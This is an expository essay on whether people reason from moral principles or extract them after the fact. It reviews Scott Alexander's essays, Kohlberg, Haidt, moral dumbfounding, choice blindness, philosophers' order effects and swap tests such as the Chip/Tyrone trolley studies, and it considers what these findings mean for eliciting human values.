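# Do people hold consistent moral principles? The evidence, and what it means for learning human values

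## The claim that people draw principles from their opinions

People usually defend their moral and political opinions by citing general rules, such as that lying is wrong, that states should run their own affairs, or that a country should look after its own citizens first. Some psychologists think people usually form the opinion first and draw the rule from it, and political writers have long noticed that people drop or swap their rules when the rules become inconvenient. If they are right, a stated rule may be a poor guide to what the same person will think about the next case.

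Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, wrote that "nobody naturally has principles" in *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental*, published on Slate Star Codex in July 2018. He argued that people start with an unsorted mix of opinions, extract some principles from it, and then follow those principles weakly. An ordinary person gets about as far as noticing that it is bad when others lie to him and concluding that maybe lying is wrong in general. Even moral philosophers, Alexander added, apply their principles inconsistently. He was responding to people who see their political opponents as moral aliens, and argued that hardly anyone is principled enough to be so different.

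His political example is federalism, the division of power between a national government and states. Federalism "allows different states to choose different policies", as Reason (2009) put it in an argument for letting each state decide on same-sex marriage. In American debate, the word often means the view that states should decide more. Alexander recalled that while the federal government opposed same-sex marriage, conservatives wanted a national decision and liberals defended states' rights, and that the two sides switched positions when the government came to support it. Other accounts support this outline. Loewen, in *This is What Flip-Flopping on States' Rights Looks Like*, describes Republicans passing a federal law in the mid-1990s to limit what states could do, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Same-sex marriage and federalism* describes the Republican side invoking states' rights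 once a court ruling against them looked likely.

Alexander then imagines a principled liberal who decided in 1995 that states' rights are good and resolved to support them forever, even when they hurt her own side. He says that if the government had first supported same-sex marriage and later turned against it, she would have formed the opposite principle and kept to it just as loyally.

### Verdicts, principles and consistency

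A man buys a used car, discovers that the seller lied to him about an accident, and thinks the seller did wrong. That is a verdict, a judgment about one particular case. If he concludes from it that lying is wrong, he has a moral principle, a general rule about which features of a case make an act right or wrong. The rule implies verdicts on cases he has not yet considered. Forming a general principle from verdicts one already holds is called principle extraction. A year later he sells the car, tells the buyer it has never been in an accident, and sees nothing wrong with that. Consistency means giving the same verdict on cases that do not differ in any feature the person's own principle counts as relevant. The man is inconsistent because his principle counts only whether the seller lied, and he and the first seller both did.

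Whether someone is inconsistent depends on the person's own principle. If the man's rule had been that lying is wrong except to people who can easily afford the loss, and his buyer was rich, he would be consistent, though still dishonest. An observer therefore has to know which principle a person holds before judging them inconsistent. This is difficult because the principle is usually what the observer was trying to find out.

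Some psychologists use "principle" in a less demanding sense. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser call any single factor a principle if varying it in a moral dilemma consistently changes people's judgments, whatever mental process causes the change. Someone can have a principle in this sense without ever having put it into words.

### Three claims in one essay

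Alexander's essay runs together three claims that can be true or false separately.

The mildest version of the claim is that people apply their principles unevenly. Alexander has never heard people who say foreigners deserve equal treatment seriously propose moving most of the budget of Medicaid, which pays for the health care of poor Americans, to clinics in Africa, where a dollar goes much further. He also didn't hear people who want no money sent abroad complain when the United States helped Japan after the Fukushima tsunami. His evidence is limited to what he has and hasn't heard people say. If the claim is right, people will give different verdicts on pairs of cases that their stated principle treats as identical, and the gaps should be easiest to find where the principle demands a sacrifice. People who accept the unwelcome verdicts would count against the claim. Alexander grants that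 a handful of them exist at each end of the debate over foreign aid, and that some people who favor equal treatment may keep quiet about Medicaid because the plan could never pass.

Apparent exceptions to a principle may also reflect unspoken conditions. *Are There Even Any Value Differences At All?*, a reply to Alexander, suggests that a nativist who backs disaster relief may support foreign aid on conditions such as nobody stealing it and there being no better use for the money at home. The reply points to two polls that asked Republicans about bombing Iran. YouGov found 23 percent in favour, while CNN found only 27 percent opposed. CNN's question was conditional, and the reply takes the deciding fact to be whether Iran was going for a nuclear weapon. The results seem contradictory if the condition is ignored, but they can fit a single policy once it is included. Two separate polls cannot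 show that any particular Republican is consistent, but they do show how easily an observer could mistake a missing condition for a contradiction.

The problem with this defence is that anyone can make a principle fit any set of verdicts by adding conditions afterwards, and a principle with enough conditions rules nothing out. The nativist's list of conditions is useful only if he can state it before he hears the next case.

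Alexander's second claim is that people reach a verdict first and find the principle afterward. This does not follow from unevenness, since someone could reason from principles every time and do it sloppily. The man with the used car extracted his principle late, but he might have gone on to live by it without a lapse. The claim predicts that when a questioner refutes someone's reason, the person will keep the verdict and offer a new reason. It also predicts that people will often fail to name the feature of a case that led to their verdict. Cushman and colleagues tested the second prediction. They expected people who had reasoned consciously to cite the principle they had used, and people who had judged by intuition to be unsure, deny that the principle mattered, or make up another explanation. Participants could usually cite one of the principles that guided their judgments but mostly could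 not cite another, which suggests that no single answer holds for all moral judgments.

If people gave up a moral judgment when their reason for it was refuted, that would count against the claim that they draw principles from their opinions. So would giving up a judgment they were comfortable with because they had learned a principle that conflicts with it. Being able to state a principle is weaker evidence, because people may construct it when asked to justify their judgments, as Cushman and colleagues concede.

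The third claim concerns the liberal of 1995, who is consistent. Alexander objects that her principle depends on who happened to be in charge of marriage policy when she formed it. (He makes a similar point about two people who feel the same pull towards their wives and towards distant strangers, but build opposite principles because each dismisses a different pull as noise.) The claim predicts that equally consistent people with similar instincts will hold opposite principles if they first met the question under opposite governments. It would count against the claim if such people converged, or if someone who worked her principle out afresh from a different set of disputes reached the same one. This is the hardest of the claims to test, because nobody can observe the same woman forming her principle under a different government.

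The claim is also less damning than Alexander makes it sound. In his example, the liberal's view of states' power depends on events largely because she generalised from a single dispute. If she had considered a dozen, including some where states' power helped people she cared about and some where it hurt them, a change of government would have affected her view much less. And a principle that someone reached by luck may still be a good one.

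"Nobody" is too strong in any case, because Alexander himself gives a counterexample. He and a former girlfriend agreed on nearly every political and social question, but he thought there was no duty to create extra happy people and she thought there was. They debated it perhaps a dozen times without coming any closer to agreement, so both convictions were strong. It may have helped that no party had a stake in the matter. But their stubbornness doesn't show whether their principles or their opinions came first, because a strong gut feeling would have been just as hard to shift as a principle.

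### Reasons first or verdicts first

The view Alexander rejects owes most to Lawrence Kohlberg, a Harvard psychologist who studied how moral thinking develops. Kohlberg gave people dilemmas and classified their reasoning, whichever answer they gave. In the best known, a man called Heinz cannot afford the drug that might save his dying wife, so he breaks into the druggist's store to steal it. *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education*, a 1971 talk, describes six stages of moral thinking, which Kohlberg derived from interviews with seventy-five American boys he followed from early adolescence. The stages run from avoiding punishment, through trading favours, winning approval and keeping order, to a social contract and finally to self-chosen principles "appealing to logical comprehensiveness, universality, and consistency". He reported that about half of most people's thinking is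 at a single stage, regardless of the dilemma. On this view, moral opinions come from a way of reasoning, and people who reach different verdicts may share the same basic values. Kohlberg's son, for example, gave up meat at four because it is bad to kill animals. He held out for six months against his parents' arguments, and when he heard about a seal hunt, he concluded that it would be all right to eat the hunters.

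The intuitionist view reverses this. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that moral judgments come from sentiment, much as judgments of beauty do, and that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". The psychologist Jonathan Haidt gave the idea its modern form. His paper *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) defines a moral intuition as a judgment that appears in consciousness suddenly, with a feeling of good or bad and no awareness of any steps leading to it. Moral reasoning is slow and deliberate, and in his model it mostly starts after the judgment has been made. The reasoner then behaves like a lawyer building a case, rather than the judge Kohlberg had imagined. Reasoning can still change judgments, chiefly between people, when one person's arguments set off a new intuition in another. Friends' disapproval can do the same without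 any argument. Haidt also allows that people can reason their way to a verdict against their first intuition, or feel differently about a case after seeing it from someone else's side. He expects the former to be rare, and to happen mainly when the intuition is weak and the person has attention to spare. He offered the model as a plausible alternative account of how people judge, not as an established fact or a claim about how they ought to judge.

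Both accounts can explain much of the same evidence. Haidt discusses a study in which the psychologist Elliot Turiel and colleagues found that people who thought life begins at conception generally opposed abortion, while people who thought it begins later generally did not. Turiel's group took the belief to be the cause of the verdict. Haidt replied that a gut feeling against abortion could equally produce the belief about conception. A correlation cannot settle this. Kohlberg's interviews cannot either, because they recorded the reasons people gave, and he assumed that those reasons had produced their judgments. His son's case is slightly better evidence that principles produce opinions, since a rule seems to have led the boy to a verdict that nobody had taught him. But Kohlberg traced the boy's dislike of killing to natural empathy, and his readiness to eat the hunters to a wish for revenge.

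*Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), published six days after the first essay, gives Alexander's own account of how extraction happens. Punishment deters wrongdoing, but few people work out the theory of deterrence. They get angry when someone wrongs them. The anger hardens into a sense that an unavenged crime leaves the world out of balance, and some people then endorse the rule that wrongdoers must suffer whether or not it prevents further crime. The idea that anger evolved to deter wrongdoing is conjecture. Alexander offers better evidence from his own reactions. He knows that he could not catch HIV by touching infected blood on a chair, but he would still hesitate. If he had to choose between eating such blood and inventing a plausible but false reason why the experts were wrong, he suspects he would invent the reason. He prefers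 to admit that he is being silly, but he calls this a hard skill and does not expect others to manage it every time.

### What this means for asking people what they value

Suppose a researcher asks people for their principles and treats the answers as a record of their values. If people apply principles unevenly, their answers will imply conclusions they reject. An official who acted on the principle cosmopolitans state would spend the Medicaid budget in Africa, and most cosmopolitans would be appalled. If people form principles after reaching verdicts, the verdicts are better evidence, and the researcher should collect many of them before asking anyone for a rule. If historical circumstances determined which principle a person holds, even a sincere and consistent answer partly reflects whom the rule was helping when the person adopted it, and the researcher needs to find that out too.

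Asking people about their moral beliefs can also change their answers. Haidt warns that an interview in which a stranger challenges every judgment forces people into a kind of reasoning they seldom do otherwise, and may not measure their real moral beliefs. In *The construction of preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1995) raises a more basic doubt about preferences in general. People often rank the same options differently when asked in ways that ought to be equivalent, and he asks in what sense their preferences then exist. Even a single survey can produce two answers. Kohlberg reports that when pollsters put Heinz's dilemma to a representative sample of American adults, 75 percent said that stealing the drug was wrong, and most said they might do it. Anyone who wanted to know what those adults valued would have to decide which answer to count.

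## Checking whether a stated principle produced the judgment

*Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) describes rationalization as favouring a conclusion because of something that is no evidence for it, such as wanting money, which then also biases the search for reasons. In the paper's example, a newspaper seller means to give Dana a $1 bill in change but gives her a $20 bill. She notices and says nothing, though she would have called it plainly wrong if she had seen a stranger do the same. She tells herself that a man who can't count change shouldn't be selling newspapers, that he sold her wet papers last week, and that almost everyone would keep the money.

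They suggest two questions for detecting rationalization. Would Dana have kept her verdict if none of these reasons had been available? And would the reasons have satisfied her if she hadn't wanted the money? A yes to the first and a no to the second suggest that she was rationalizing. Neither answer is proof, since a rationalizer can happen to find an excellent reason. Looking for a reason after reaching a verdict is also not a fault in itself. People who are rightly confident that it is wrong to kill an unwilling person for his organs, even to save five others, can reasonably look for the principle that explains why.

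Nobody can rerun Dana's morning without the $20 bill, but experimenters can run similar tests. They can argue people out of their reasons and see whether they keep their verdicts, or change their verdicts by some irrelevant means and see whether their principles change too. The results are easy to misread because people may give reasons in an interview that had nothing to do with their judgments, and this can happen in two ways. Some people judge by a principle they can't put into words, and a researcher can still recover it from enough of their verdicts. Others derive a principle from a verdict they have already reached, and that principle may not predict their next verdict at all.

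### Asking people for their reasons

Cushman and colleagues first established which principles people were using, then asked whether people knew them. They wrote pairs of stories that differed in one respect. In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar. The man slows the boxcar, which saves five people further along the track. Frank pushes the man instead, so the only difference is physical contact. Jeff fails to pull a lever that would have kept the man from falling, so the harm results from an omission. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track but also drops a man there. The man's death is a side effect of saving the five, whereas in Evan's story it is the means of saving them.

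The researchers analysed the ratings of 332 visitors to a website, who each scored 32 stories from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). The stories made up eighteen pairs, six for each principle. In seventeen pairs the average ratings differed in the predicted direction by more than chance would explain. In the last pair the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. The site then showed people some of the pairs they had rated differently and asked them why. The researchers counted an explanation as sufficient if it named a real difference between the stories that could account for the two ratings. The table gives the share of the 526 explanations that had each feature, and an explanation could have more than one.

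| What people wrote | Action worse than omission | Contact worse than no contact | Intended harm worse than side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sufficient explanation | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| That they were unsure how to explain | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| That the two stories did not differ morally | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| That they had made a slip, or facts not in the story | 10% | 32% | 29% |
| A reason that did not fit their own ratings | 6% | 10% | 16% |

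The right-hand column clearly shows poor self-knowledge. People's ratings followed the distinction between intended harm and side effects in all six pairs, but fewer than a third of their explanations could account for the ratings. Anyone who asked these people to list their principles would have missed one that was guiding their judgments.

Most people could name the contact principle, but many of them then rejected it. One wrote, "I guess I was fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive". Cushman and colleagues think people reacted to contact without noticing, worked out the principle when they saw their two ratings side by side, and decided it was morally irrelevant. If so, they inferred the principle from their verdicts but did not adopt it. It is unclear what a researcher should record for someone whose verdicts depend on a feature they think should not count.

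The results for action and omission are consistent with people reasoning from a principle, but here too people may have worked out the principle only when asked.

Most of the intention effects were small, between a quarter and half a point on the seven-point scale. Some people may therefore have been explaining a gap that was only random variation, and "I clicked the wrong button" may have been true. If slips were the only cause, such explanations should have been equally common for all three principles, but people gave them after 9 percent of the intention and contact pairs they judged and only 5 percent of the action pairs. The differences between the principles also remained after adjusting for the size of the gap in ratings. A quarter of the sample had some formal education in moral philosophy, so the general public would probably find it harder to explain their judgments.

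### Taking the reasons away

In an unpublished study from 2000, Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy told 31 students at the University of Virginia several stories. In the best known, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, decide on holiday to have sex once. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer then argued against whatever reasons the students gave for condemning them. If a student mentioned inbreeding, the interviewer pointed to the contraception. The share of students who said the siblings had done nothing wrong rose only from 20 percent to 32 percent. Many of the others said they knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why. Haidt's group called this moral dumbfounding and defined it as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons".

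If that description is right, these students answer yes to the first question about Dana, because they kept their verdict after losing their reasons for it. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) reply in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* that the students never lost their reasons. They first asked 24 undergraduates to rate how believable the story was, from 0 to 100. These undergraduates readily believed that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that the sex would leave the relationship unharmed (25) or have no bad consequences for anyone (20).

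Next they ran an interview of Haidt's kind with 28 students. Of these, 21 disapproved of the siblings' act, and none of the 19 who heard the counterargument changed their minds. By the end, 15 had chosen an option admitting that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. But all 21 also said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences, which suggests that the 15 were not really dumbfounded. Many had also dropped the reason that the act *could* have caused harm. The counterargument doesn't answer that reason, since people can condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely. When the interviewers pointed out the contradiction, the students agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to assume that no harm would follow.

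In a third study, with 53 students, Royzman and colleagues counted students as lacking reasons only if they accepted both that the siblings' act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only when it harms someone. Fourteen students met both conditions, and four of them had disapproved of the act. In interviews, one of the four changed her verdict, another changed her principle, and a third said he had only been reporting what society thinks, which left one of the 53 students dumbfounded.

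McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, think this method credits people with reasons too readily. They imagine Pat, who doesn't want to go swimming because changing and drying off is too much effort. His friend adds that a surfing competition will make the place crowded, and Pat says "Yeah exactly!" He endorses the reason, but it played no part in his decision. Similarly, a student who ticks a box about harm may have condemned the siblings for some other reason. McHugh and colleagues therefore credited people with a reason only if they had also given it in their own words when asked to explain their verdict.

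This changes the count a good deal. In their first study of 110 people, 14 would count as having no reason under Royzman's rule, and 52 do under the stricter rule for crediting reasons. Twenty people chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason", including none of the 14 and eight of the 52. In a later study, 88 of 502 people chose that answer. That study also suggests that endorsing a reason can mean little. Of the 125 people who said there was nothing wrong with what the siblings did, 66 had endorsed either the view that breaking norms is inherently wrong or the belief that harm would follow.

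McHugh and colleagues also tested whether people applied their concern about harm elsewhere. They asked 111 people about boxing, contact sports and risky activities in general, and found just one who stated the harm principle, endorsed it and applied it throughout. This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems, because the principle they tested was that it is wrong for two people to do anything that might cause harm, and hardly anyone believes that. Someone can consistently think that siblings shouldn't risk wrecking their family and that boxers may risk a broken nose. The result counts against the broad principle as the source of the verdict, but McHugh and colleagues allow that narrower principles about harm may be at work.

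The rate of dumbfounding for this story is therefore between one student in 53 and about one person in five, depending on how much evidence a researcher requires before counting someone as having a reason. The original figures suggested about two in three. In all three of McHugh's studies, more people gave a reason than admitted to having none.

Even real dumbfounding is poor evidence of extraction, because dumbfounded people fail to state a principle. They may be applying a principle that doesn't rest on a deeper one. Cushman and colleagues point out that the students' verdicts require only the rule that brothers and sisters should not have sex, and a person can hold that rule without being able to justify it. Or the interviewer may have asked about the wrong thing. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were dumbfounded by harmless but offensive behaviour much less often when they had to justify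 a judgment of the person's character instead of the act.

An experiment by Haidt and Björklund provides better evidence that the verdict does not depend on the reasoning. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a web page on this literature, quotes the finding from a 2008 publication. Half of the participants were given a distracting task. They were dumbfounded more often, but the distraction did not change their verdicts or make them easier to persuade. Explaining the verdict seems to have taken mental effort that reaching it did not.

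### Swapping a recorded answer

Another way to test a person's reasons is to ask her to explain an opinion she never gave. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) did this in *Lifting The Veil of Morality*, using a conjuring trick built into a paper questionnaire. Participants gave their opinions on moral statements about general principles and dilemmas then in the news. The trick then reversed two of the statements, so that each participant's sheet showed the opposite of the views she had just given on them. The experimenters asked her to read out three statements, including the two reversed ones, and discuss her answers.

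Scientific American reported that about half of the participants did not detect the changes, and that 69 percent accepted at least one altered statement as their own. Fifty-three percent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view on at least one of the altered statements. Psychologists call this effect choice blindness. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* lists other experiments that found it with attractive faces, consumer products, political opinions and psychiatric symptoms, and notes that it persists when researchers account for inattention and social pressure.

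When someone defends an answer that the experimenters changed with a conjuring trick, her reasons cannot have produced it. This directly shows that people can make up sincere-sounding reasons to fit a verdict. It doesn't show that they do the same for their real answers. A man who reasoned his way to an opinion about surveillance might forget which box he ticked, trust the paper, and argue the other side well. The experiment does show that many people don't know their own recorded opinions well enough to notice a reversal within minutes, and that they don't notice they are inventing the defence.

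The effect is also far from universal. Almost a third of the participants accepted neither alteration, and 47 percent never argued unequivocally for a reversed view. In *How To Change the Opinion On Opinion Change?*, Hall writes that such results threaten the foundation of survey psychology. That may be true of surveys that treat every ticked answer as a settled conviction. Hall told Scientific American, "I don't feel we have exposed people or fooled them," and described the participants as open and flexible. For someone collecting principles, these results mean that a fluent defence of a view is no sign that the person holds it firmly, or held it at all before the interview.

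### Changing the verdict by reordering the cases

The most direct test of extraction is to change a person's verdict and then ask them for the principle. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tried this on professional philosophers. They used the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. This is the intention principle that visitors to Cushman's website followed but could not state, though philosophers know it by name.

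Two of the cases, called Push and Switch, resemble the stories above. In Push, someone saves five people by shoving a man in front of a runaway boxcar. In Switch, someone saves them by diverting the boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person. Which case a participant read first was random.

The order mattered mainly for Switch. According to Schwitzgebel, people who read Push first call it bad and then tend to call Switch similarly bad, while people who read Switch first tend to accept it but still condemn Push. So 73 percent of the philosophers who started with Push rated the two cases the same, against 54 percent of those who started with Switch. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, gives 75 and 50 percent for philosophers with PhDs who worked in ethics.

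At the end of the questionnaire, the researchers asked whether using a person's death as a means to save several others is better than, worse than or the same as causing the death as a side effect. Someone who accepts the doctrine would answer "worse." Among the philosophers who had started with Switch, many of whom now had two different ratings to justify, 62 percent chose that answer, compared with 46 percent of those who had started with Push.

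The researchers also varied the order of some cases about moral luck, such as a drunk driver who hits a tree and one who hits a girl. Everyone read the same cases before saying whether they endorsed the doctrine. Among the philosophers, 70 percent endorsed it when the order of both pairs encouraged people to treat the cases in each pair differently, compared with 28 percent when the order of both encouraged people to treat them alike. Among specialists in ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 percent.

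This is much better evidence of extraction than dumbfounding or choice blindness. The order of two stories is not a reason for or against the doctrine of double effect, and since the order was random, it must have affected the answers. Still, a philosopher who starts with Push might decide on the spot that killing one person to save others is always wrong, apply this to Switch, and reject the doctrine for the same reason. Her principle would then have come before her second verdict, even though the order of the cases led her to it. But the order of the luck cases also affected how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine, which has nothing to do with luck. That looks more like the order put philosophers in a general mood to draw or refuse distinctions, and they chose the principle to match.

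The order of the cases affected whether other academics in the study thought actions worse than omissions, but it did not affect philosophers' views on this. Order did affect philosophers' views on double effect, while non-philosophers did not show the predicted shift. Schwitzgebel suspects that many of the non-philosophers did not connect an abstract question about means and side effects with the boxcar cases they had read much earlier. If so, fitting a principle to one's verdicts takes some skill, and philosophers have more of it.

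Some philosophers think that ethics should start from verdicts on cases and look for principles that explain them. One reader of Schwitzgebel's blog thought he was treating this method as a fallacy. Schwitzgebel answered that the problem is what influences the verdicts. If a principle depends on a factor that the philosopher herself would reject as irrelevant, then she isn't judging cases by consistently following principles. He and Ellis use the same distinction to separate rationalization from honest searching after the fact.

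### The follow-up with time to reflect

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, repeated the experiment with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had them in other subjects. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to variants of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. The instructions worked, raising the median time on the first case from 49 to 98 seconds.

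But the order effect on verdicts did not shrink. Across all participants, 45 percent rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came second, and 24 percent did when it came first. Reflection made people less likely to rate the cases the same in either order, but it did not detectably change the gap between the two orders. A separate test varied only the wording of a choice between a safe and a risky rescue plan. Among philosophers, 79 percent chose the risky plan when the wording gave the number of people who would die, and 32 percent chose it when the wording gave the number who would be saved.

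The effect on the principle, however, disappeared. Of the philosophers who saw Switch first, 59 percent endorsed double effect, against 62 percent of those who saw it second. Even allowing for uncertainty, this result rules out an effect as large as the 16 points found in 2012, at least under the new conditions. The new study added the rescue plans, dropped the luck cases and made half of the participants reflect. Only 66 philosophers were in a setting close to the original and had not heard of the earlier research, which is too few to tell whether the old effect was still there. Schwitzgebel and Cushman call their findings on principles equivocal, and that seems right. The shift from 70 to 28 percent is striking, but it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

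The follow-up did find some other signs of extraction. Some participants read a version in which a lever drops the man through a trapdoor, so nobody touches him. The doctrine of double effect treats this the same as pushing him, since his death is a means either way. Yet among non-philosophers, 60 percent of those who had read about the push endorsed the doctrine, against 50 percent of those who had read about the trapdoor. The push made those who read about it see a bigger difference from Switch, and they apparently used the doctrine to explain a difference that came partly from physical contact. The philosophers showed a similar but smaller gap, 63 percent against 57, but it could easily be chance.

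### How many people change, and do experts?

We can infer little about any one philosopher from the averages. If 73 percent rate the cases the same in one order and 54 percent in the other, at least 19 percent would answer differently if the order changed. The other 81 percent might be unaffected. Schwitzgebel accepts that most people could be immune, given his data, but he gives two reasons to worry. First, people who resist this influence may be swayed by another, such as mood or the company they are in. Second, arguments combine judgments, and if each of five judgments has an independent 20 percent chance of being unstable, the chance that all five are stable is only about a third.

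Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* explains that early experiments of this kind nearly all tested people without training, and that defenders of philosophers' intuitions about cases replied that the results don't apply to professionals. Tobia et al. point out that this defence requires philosophers' intuitions to be both different from other people's and less open to irrelevant influences. Their own experiments supported only the first requirement. Both philosophers and other people judged an act differently depending on whether they imagined doing it themselves or watching someone else do it. The effect was about the same size in both groups, but in opposite directions.

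The philosopher Regina Rini raised a more interesting objection to the 2012 study. Peter Singer has written for over forty years about whether it is consistent to save a drowning child and give nothing to the global poor, so he would not need to work out an answer if someone asked him. Philosophers who already know the boxcar cases should likewise remember what they think, and the order of the cases should not affect their answers. Perhaps the ones who changed their answers had never settled on a view and would not claim to have one.

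To test this, the 2015 study asked philosophers about their prior knowledge and opinions. Of the philosophers, 77 percent said they knew the cases and the doctrine, 40 percent said they had held a stable opinion beforehand, and 20 percent called themselves experts on the issue. None of these groups showed smaller order effects on their verdicts than the other philosophers. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26 percent gave the cases the same rating in one order and 56 percent did in the other. Rini replied that "stable" is a vague word in a questionnaire, and that few professionals like to call their own opinions unstable. She would rather test philosophers who rely on a particular intuition in their published work and claim that it is reliable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who made these cases famous, would change her answer with the order,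 but they say they have not yet found evidence of a level of expertise at which the effect disappears.

Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood objected that people may learn something from the first case, which would make it reasonable to judge the second one differently. Schwitzgebel (2015) thinks it unlikely that professional philosophers learned much from a brief survey. He adds that the objection doesn't apply to the question about double effect, because participants answered it after seeing all the cases. This is a good answer for the 2012 data, but it depends on a result that the follow-up failed to replicate, and his reply does not mention that failure. The order effect on philosophers' verdicts is well supported, but the evidence that their principles shift to match is mixed.

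Some people do seem to follow a principle to a verdict they dislike. Schwitzgebel and Ellis give the example of readers who accept Singer's argument that the well-off should give most of their wealth to charity. They suspect that few of the philosophers it convinced wanted to be convinced, and that most would rather have kept enjoying their phones and restaurant meals with a clear conscience. This is an impression rather than a count, but such cases should not exist if principles only ever justify what people already think. Singer's argument also starts from a verdict, that one must save a child drowning nearby. Readers who draw a principle from that verdict and then apply it to their own bank accounts are reasoning from the principle, even though they got it from a verdict.

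## Changing who benefits and asking again

A moral principle should not depend on the order of two cases, and most principles should not depend on which side gains from the verdict. Someone who thinks presidents should be free to act without Congress ought to think so whichever party holds the White House. The swap test checks whether people are consistent in this way. A researcher writes two versions of a question that differ only in who benefits, gives each version to a different group, and compares the answers. If the researcher assigns the versions at random, the two groups should hold similar principles, so a gap too large to be chance must come from the swap.

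The gap also gives the minimum share of people whose answers depend on the swap. Suppose 70 percent of one group approve when president A does something, and 60 percent of the other group disapprove when president B does it. Those shares add up to 130 percent, so at least 30 percent of people would approve of A's action and disapprove of B's if they answered each question without having seen the other. The real share could be higher, and could be well above zero even when the averages match, because people on opposite sides may change their answers in opposite directions and cancel each other out. Researchers therefore compare the versions separately for liberals and conservatives, or for each party.

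The weak point of any swap test is the assumption that only an irrelevant feature has changed. Consistency depends on a person's own principle, so the researcher has to find out whether participants think the feature should count.

### Sacrificing Chip or Tyrone

Before changing any details about the people involved, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The motivated use of moral principles*, asked 238 students in California which facts about a victim should count in deciding whether to harm someone for a greater good. Eighty-seven percent said race was irrelevant, and the same share said so of nationality, but only 38 percent said so of age. Liberals and conservatives did not differ reliably in their answers.

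Their five studies set two kinds of principle against each other. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, so they may permit killing one innocent person to save many. Deontologists think some acts are wrong whatever good comes of them. In the first study, 88 students read about someone who throws a large man in front of a trolley to save 100 people. In half the copies, the man was named Tyrone Payton and the 100 people were members of the New York Philharmonic. In the other half, he was named Chip Ellsworth III and they were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The researchers expected readers to picture Tyrone as Black and Chip as white. The students rated the act and some general statements, such as that we should never kill innocent people even if the net result is better. Liberals were more consequentialist when the victim was Chip. The students leaned left overall, and the more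 conservative among them gave similar ratings for both men.

A second study asked 176 students and members of the public about a crowded lifeboat that will sink unless someone throws out a badly injured man, who is going to die anyway. This time only the man's name changed, and the pattern was the same. When the researchers asked the members of the public whether they would have answered differently if the man had been of another race, 92 percent said no.

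Another study, of 144 students early in the Iraq War, varied nationality instead. The students read about military leaders who approved an attack knowing it might kill civilians. Conservatives accepted this more readily when Americans attacked and Iraqi civilians died than when Iraqi insurgents attacked and American civilians died. Liberals showed no reliable difference. In the last study, 92 students first unscrambled sentences containing either patriotic words, such as "flag" and "loyal", or multicultural ones, such as "diversity". Those given patriotic words then accepted Iraqi deaths more readily, averaging 4.17 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.59 for those given multicultural words. The words made no reliable difference when the victims were American.

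The remaining study matters most to anyone collecting principles, because the same 38 students read both trolley stories, one after the other. The table shows their average support for consequentialism in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers spread. Zero is the average for the whole sample.

| Victim in the first story | Liberals, first answer | Liberals, second answer | Conservatives, first answer | Conservatives, second answer |
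|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyrone | −0.45 | −0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Chip | 0.19 | 0.19 | −0.18 | −0.10 |

Students answered the two stories in nearly the same way. Twenty-four of them gave identical ratings, and the correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. All 38 wrote that race should not affect the decision. But liberals who read about Tyrone first were less willing to sacrifice either man than liberals who read about Chip first. They resemble Alexander's liberal of 1995, who adopts whichever principle suits her side at the time and then sticks to it. A researcher who checked only whether each student's two answers matched would have found almost perfect consistency and missed the effect of which name came first.

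But this study is small, and its statistics make the evidence look stronger than it is. The key test has 68 degrees of freedom (roughly, independent pieces of evidence left over for judging chance). Thirty-eight people can provide that many only if each person's two nearly identical answers are counted separately. The conservatives' first answers also differ by about as much as the liberals' do, in the opposite direction, and Uhlmann and colleagues attribute that difference to chance.

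The other studies have their own problems. "Chip Ellsworth III" sounds rich as well as white, and the researchers had not asked whether wealth should count. The Iraq study changed the attackers along with the victims, so a conservative who accepted civilian deaths only in a just cause, and thought only the Americans had one, could have applied a single principle to both versions. Psychologists have since had trouble replicating other results that relied on scrambled sentences. Every study also combined ratings of the act with ratings of the general statements, so it is unclear how far the principles themselves shifted. In four of the five, the main result only narrowly reached statistical significance. The lifeboat study has the fewest problems, and it does suggest that a name can influence people who sincerely think it shouldn't.

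### The same power for Bush and for Obama

In *Institutional Flip-Flops*, Posner and Sunstein (2016) applied the swap test to arguments about how much power institutions should have. One example is the recess appointment. A US president normally needs the Senate's consent to appoint judges and senior officials, but can fill a vacancy alone while the Senate is in recess. Posner and Sunstein argue that people abandon some positions on such powers as soon as their own side would gain from the opposite rule. In two surveys, they asked different groups the same questions but swapped the politicians, so that some people judged George W. Bush and others judged Barack Obama.

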